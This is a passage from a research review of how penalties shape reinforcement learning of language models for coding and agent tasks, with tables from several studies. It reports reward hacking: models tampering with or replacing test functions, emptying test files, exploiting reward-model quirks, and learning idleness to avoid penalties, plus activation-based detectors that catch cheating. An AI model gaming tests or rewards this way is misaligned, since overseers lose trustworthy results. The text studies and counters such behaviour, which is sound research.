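The trained model revised its program exactly once on all 164 HumanEval tasks and on 1,139 of 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks. The penalty doesn't apply to a single revision, so the more likely cause is a positive bonus for efficiency. That bonus includes 1/n for a correct program after n rounds, so a second revision halves that term. A positive reward can apparently also lead a model to stop early. The bonus doesn't seem to have done any harm here. Removing it lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 52.2% to 42.4%,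 while removing the penalty lowered scores on four benchmarks by at most 1.8 points.

Li and Shi found that adding a penalty per step made training less efficient in their four-stage file task. They think such a penalty is useful only on very long tasks.

### Penalties for code that doesn't run

A model penalised for writing programs that crash can avoid the penalty by writing simpler code or none at all. In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems with the help of short Python programs. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. In one experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they subtracted 0.5 if the answer contained code that failed to run. This did not improve the model's accuracy. They suspect that the penalty encouraged code too simple to solve the problem, but they don't report how complex the code was.

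*CoRT* (2025) reports better results with a smaller penalty in a similar setting. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one earned 0, and the model lost 0.1 only if every piece of code in its answer failed. On AIME 2024, this penalty raised the best score of one 1.5-billion-parameter model from 37.9% to 43.1% and that of another from 38.3% to 41.0%. A penalty of 0.5 made performance worse. The researchers believe it discouraged the models from experimenting with code.

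The experiments differed in their rules as well as the size of their penalties. In the *CoRT* experiments, a model could run code several times and avoided the penalty if any run succeeded. Li, Zou and Liu allowed only one run per answer by default, so a model could not correct a mistake before losing 0.5. The only certain way to avoid the penalty was to leave out the code.

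## How can penalties be designed to avoid these traps?

A model falls into these traps when the easiest way to avoid a penalty is something other than good work. Designers can reward the right action as well as penalizing the wrong one, change the penalty's weight during training, or apply the penalty only to the part of an answer that went wrong. Some evidence supports each of these remedies, though much of it comes from tasks other than programming.

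### Four rules from experiments with agents

One of Li and Shi's four rules for designing a penalty is to penalise actions that a program can check, such as deleting a directory, rather than a lack of progress. If every unproductive step carries a penalty, an agent can avoid it by taking no steps.

The outcome reward also has to remain the main reason to act, because a penalty alone leads to the inaction trap. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model for coding agents, describes a reward that gives the task score the highest weight.

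Li and Shi also pair each penalty with credit for the right action, since with a penalty alone, doing the right thing earns the same reward as doing nothing. Suppose an agent should read a file before overwriting it, and all eight attempts at a task fail. The table applies the GRPO formula with only a penalty of 0.5 for overwriting an unread file, and then with an added credit of 0.5 for reading the file first.

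| Behaviour | Attempts | Advantage, penalty only | Advantage, penalty and credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites without reading | 4 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| Stops without acting | 3 | +1.00 | +0.54 |
| Reads, then overwrites | 1 | +1.00 | +1.98 |

With the penalty alone, the three idle attempts have a combined advantage of 3, and the attempt that followed the rule has 1. Adding the credit changes these to 1.62 and 1.98. The credit has to go to the right action itself, because rewarding every attempt that merely avoids the fault would also reward the idle ones and leave the advantages unchanged.

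Finally, the right action must be reachable and hard to fake. If the agent never reads the file, it never earns the credit, so Li and Shi start training with a few scripted demonstrations. They phase out the penalties and credits once the agent reliably follows the rules. Without the phase-out, the agent in their four-stage file task drifted towards long episodes full of unnecessary compliance.

Tests of the full recipe used system-administration and customer-service tasks, with rules such as not repeating a request that had just been refused. Agents trained only on the outcome solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every episode. Adding the penalty without the paired credit and the demonstrations did not reliably produce agents that both solved the tasks and followed the rules. Only the full recipe did so consistently across five runs.

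Pairing a penalty with credit may not be enough if the penalty is badly chosen. In theorem proving, failed proof steps were easy to check, but two of the three runs that combined a penalty for them with credit still collapsed. Failed steps are a normal part of looking for a proof, whereas an agent rarely needs to delete a directory to finish its task.

### Exact rules and learned judges

Some faults are hard to express as a rule, so a designer might ask a model to detect them instead. Li and Shi compared an exact rule with a model judging its own behaviour. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on customer-service tasks that it almost always failed, with three runs per method. The judge was either updated along with the policy or frozen at the start.

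| Source of the penalty | Violations per episode | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 0.38 ± 0.44 | 0.33 ± 0.47 |
| Self-judge, updated during training | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0 |
| Self-judge, frozen | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0 |

The self-judge caught every violation the rule caught, but about 6% of its flags were false alarms. Because the frozen judge failed too, Li and Shi attribute the failure to the false alarms rather than to changes in the judge during training.

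The test is less decisive than they suggest. An average success of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47 is what three runs would give if one succeeded completely and two failed, so even the exact rule was unreliable. The judge's error rate is also hard to interpret. If 94% of the cases it saw were violations, a judge that flagged everything would catch every violation, and only 6% of its flags would be false alarms. But it would penalize every attempt equally, so the model would learn nothing from the penalty. In the test-tampering experiments, penalties from a probe that was right only about 80% of the time did prevent cheating, so a few false alarms don't always make a penalty ineffective.

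A learned detector has since worked well in coding. *HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one on the internal activations that Qwen3-8B computes while it writes code. The detector learned to recognise cheating attempts, whether or not they succeeded. This addresses a gap in the tampering experiments, where programs that replaced the test function and also solved the problem escaped the penalty. Given a cheating attempt and an honest attempt at the same problem, the best version gave the cheating one the higher score 99.7% of the time. With strong penalties based on the detector, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the model kept producing honest, correct solutions.

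The starting rates were high because the prompts encouraged cheating. With a neutral prompt, the model took a shortcut in only 0.9% of attempts. Jiang and colleagues also trained the detector on the same model and the same kind of task, so the result doesn't show that the detector would detect a new kind of exploit.

A good detector may be more useful if the penalty grows with the reward a cheating program earns. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found that a discount of this kind worked better than a flat deduction in a coding environment with a flaw that models can exploit. The paper attributes this to the discount falling mainly on cheating programs that earn the full reward of 3.5, which drive the spread of cheating. Cheating programs that earn almost nothing are usually below their group's average already.

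### Letting training set the weight

All these penalties require the designer to choose a size, which has to outweigh the gain from cheating without making inaction the best option. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, replace that choice with a target. The designer might allow the model to break a rule in at most 1% of attempts, and training adjusts the penalty's weight until the model meets the limit. The method uses an expression called a Lagrangian:

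L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σ λ_k × (J_k(π) − d_k)

Here π is the policy, J_R is its average reward, J_k is the share of attempts that break rule k, d_k is the share the designer allows, and λ_k is the weight of the penalty. Training changes the policy to increase L and changes the weights to decrease it. In the standard form, each weight changes by

λ_k ← max(0, λ_k + η × (J_k − d_k))

where η is a step size. If the limit is 1% and the model breaks the rule in 9% of attempts, the weight rises by 0.08η. If the rate falls to 0.5%, the weight drops by 0.005η, and the reward has more influence again. Girgis and colleagues also rescale the weights so that those of the reward and all the penalties add up to 1.

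Even with this replacement for the minimum-penalty calculation, penalizing test tampering would require a good detector. If the model found an exploit that the detector missed, the measured rate of tampering would fall, and so would the penalty's weight.

GRPO's division by the spread causes a further problem. The obvious approach is to combine the reward and the penalties into one number, then normalise it. But each penalty then has an effective weight of

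λ_k × σ_k / σ_S

where σ_k is the spread of violations of rule k within the group and σ_S is the spread of the combined number. Changing one weight changes σ_S, and therefore the effective weight of everything else.

The distortion is greatest when every program fails. Take the earlier group of eight programs for 2048 in which none wins and three are constant functions. Dividing by the spread cancels the penalty's size there, so training could reduce the weight from 0.5 to 0.01 without changing the update. Girgis and colleagues instead normalise the reward and each penalty separately and apply the weights afterwards:

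A_i = λ_R × (R_i − R̄)/σ_R − Σ λ_k × (C_k,i − C̄_k)/σ_k

C_k,i is 1 if attempt i breaks rule k and 0 if it doesn't. The next table shows the difference for the group with three constant functions.

| Weight of the penalty | Combined first, lazy / other | Normalised separately, lazy / other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.29 / +0.77 | −0.65 / +0.39 |
| 0.01 | −1.29 / +0.77 | −0.01 / +0.01 |

An experiment in a small grid world fits this explanation. An agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava, and it earned a reward only at the goal. When Girgis and colleagues combined the signals before normalising them, even a fixed weight of 0.01 on the lava penalty made the agent avoid lava almost completely. When they normalised the signals separately, the agent's behaviour changed gradually with the weight, and it reached the goal more often.

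They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan routes for a simulated car, with 99% compliance targets for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and driving in the right direction. The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and any serious violation in a scene makes that scene's score 0.

| Training | Ordinary scenes | Harder, altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
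| GRPO on the overall score | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Target rates, combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Target rates, normalised separately | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| Target rates, PPO | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Training directly on the overall score, which resembles a hard check that marks an attempt as failed, left the model worse than before. The target rates worked much better, but the car stayed on the road in only 92.8% of ordinary scenes, short of the 99% target. It also made slightly less progress along its route than before training. PPO, which uses a second model to estimate future rewards, did better on the harder scenes with the same targets.

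On school mathematics problems, separate normalisation raised the share of correct answers from 64.0% to 71.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 73.1% to 88.7% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The main reward in this test was for short answers, and correctness was one of the constraints. Answers also became longer, and the larger model's more than doubled in length.

Girgis and colleagues didn't test their method on code, but in *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested separate normalisation on code with fixed weights. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards for the share of tests passed, for short correct answers and for code that ran without errors. Compared with GRPO, this lowered the share of programs that crashed or failed to compile by 0.7 to 2.0 points on four benchmarks and changed the share of tests passed by at most 0.7 points.

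Rewarding code that runs is equivalent to penalising code that doesn't, so these runs also test the penalty that did not help in *ToRL*. Adding this reward to the other two under GDPO cut the share of faulty programs on CodeContests from 13.2% to 2.5%, but it also lowered the share of tests passed on all four benchmarks, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. Normalising each signal separately keeps a small penalty from dominating a group, but the penalty can still compete with the main goal.

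Removing the division by the spread would also let the weights matter. But when Liu and colleagues tried this on a task that required calling software tools, the trained model formatted none of its outputs correctly, compared with 76% under GRPO and 81% with separate normalisation.

### Blaming the faulty line

A penalty for a failed program normally applies to every token in it, including the correct ones. When training agents, Li and Shi avoid this by applying each penalty only to the tokens of the offending action. When they added the penalties and credits to the episode's total reward instead, the agent needed twice as many episodes to learn the four-stage file task.

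The faulty part is harder to find when a program runs to the end but gives the wrong answer. Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, compare such a program with a correct reference program. They run both on the first test that the model's program fails and record the values of the variables. A second language model uses these records to find the earliest point where the two programs differ. Only the tokens at that point receive the advantage.

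One of their examples is a program that finds the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence in a list. For the list 1, 3, 3, 5 the answer is 3, but the program returns 4 because it compares numbers with "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than". It first differs from a correct program when it compares the two 3s. If the program had 200 tokens and an advantage of −0.5, spreading the penalty evenly would give each token −0.0025. Concentrating it on a five-token comparison would give each of those tokens −0.1, forty times as much, and the other tokens would get no penalty.

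Kumar and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model with 16 attempts per problem. They also varied where the penalty fell.

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 65.4% |
| GRPO, whole program | 79.0% | 67.4% |
| Random part of the program that ran | 79.6% | 67.1% |
| Last difference from the reference | 80.2% | 67.5% |
| Earliest difference from the reference | 82.1% | 68.9% |

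The random version did about as well as ordinary GRPO, so the benefit seems to come from finding the right place to penalise, not just from penalising fewer tokens. However, the gain is small. On HumanEval, 3.1 points is about five of the 164 problems, and training took 18% longer.

The method also depends on a good debugger. The table shows results with a 7-billion-parameter debugger. With a 1.5-billion-parameter one, the model scored 78.9% and 66.1%, slightly below ordinary GRPO on both benchmarks, although Kumar and colleagues describe the gains with the smaller debugger as meaningful.

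Partial credit can make the concentrated update harmful. The reward is the share of tests passed, so a faulty program can score above its group's average. If the program with the wrong comparison passed 70% of its tests in a group averaging 50%, its advantage would be +0.2. The published formula would assign all of that advantage to the faulty comparison, making the bug more likely. Setting positive advantages to zero for programs that fail any test would prevent this.

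Comparing programs with a single reference can also discourage good alternatives. The method counts a program as breaking a constraint if its structure differs too much from the reference, even if the program is correct. Kumar and colleagues say this was rare in their data and suggest exempting programs that pass all their tests. For 2048, a program that plans ahead could be counted as a violation if the reference program is greedy.

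Many tasks have no reference solution. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes a method for interactive programs that starts from a written list of requirements. When the program fails a requirement, the training environment looks for the code responsible and then for related code, such as functions that read or change the same variables.

### Adding penalties as exploits appear

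Designers can't write a rule for an exploit they haven't thought of. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues have a language model write the rules during training. They tested this on clinical counselling and creative writing, not on code. In both tasks, the main reward came from a reward model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer.

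Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the latest answers with their scores. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward and proposes at most one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every answer against the current list, and each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5. A penalty is removed from the list once no sampled answer triggers it.

In creative writing, the system penalised excessive length at step 25, later removed the penalty, and had to add it again at step 45. Removing a penalty keeps the list short, but the reward model still rewards the behaviour, so the behaviour can return.

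| Training | Counselling, best score | Counselling, final score | Writing, best score | Writing, final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Counselling scores run from 1 to 6 and writing scores from 0 to 100. Without the penalties, the reward model's own score kept rising while these outside scores fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The penalties reduced such habits and let useful training continue for longer. Each row of the table appears to come from one run per task, but two other judges also preferred the counselling model trained with penalties.

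Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 comparisons that showed the bad habits as the worse choice, retrained the reward model and started again. The policy found mostly different exploits, and the counselling score again rose and then fell.

This is a better result than in *RLNVR*, where accumulating penalties ended with a model that copied its instructions. In the counselling runs, the final model triggered fewer than two penalties per reply on average, so the total deduction was usually less than 1. Baldo and colleagues also didn't divide by the spread of the rewards, which would have magnified small differences between similar answers. Either could help explain why the penalties didn't lead to a similar failure.

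### What these methods cost

Li and Shi wrote most of their rules by hand. In the four-stage file task, they replaced these with three general rules based on whether a tool reads, changes or checks something, or ends the task, and the agent learned almost as efficiently. But general rules of this kind caused the collapse in the airline experiment, so someone still has to check whether a rule fits the task.

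Checking the detector can take more work than writing it. For *HackTrace*, a language model individually judged 136,900 attempts. The first round of labelling had skipped many failed attempts, and a later check found 8,413 more cases of cheating, including some where the coding model had emptied the test file. Evolving penalties need a model to judge every answer during training. Target rates avoid the need to tune a penalty's size by hand, but the designer has to choose the limits and how quickly the weights change.

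Some requirements are difficult to write as rules. Li and Shi point out that a rule for determining which permitted change an airline customer wanted would amount to a full description of the task. In the game 2048, a short rule can detect a function that always moves left, but a rule for detecting good planning would have to contain much of the strategy the model is supposed to discover.
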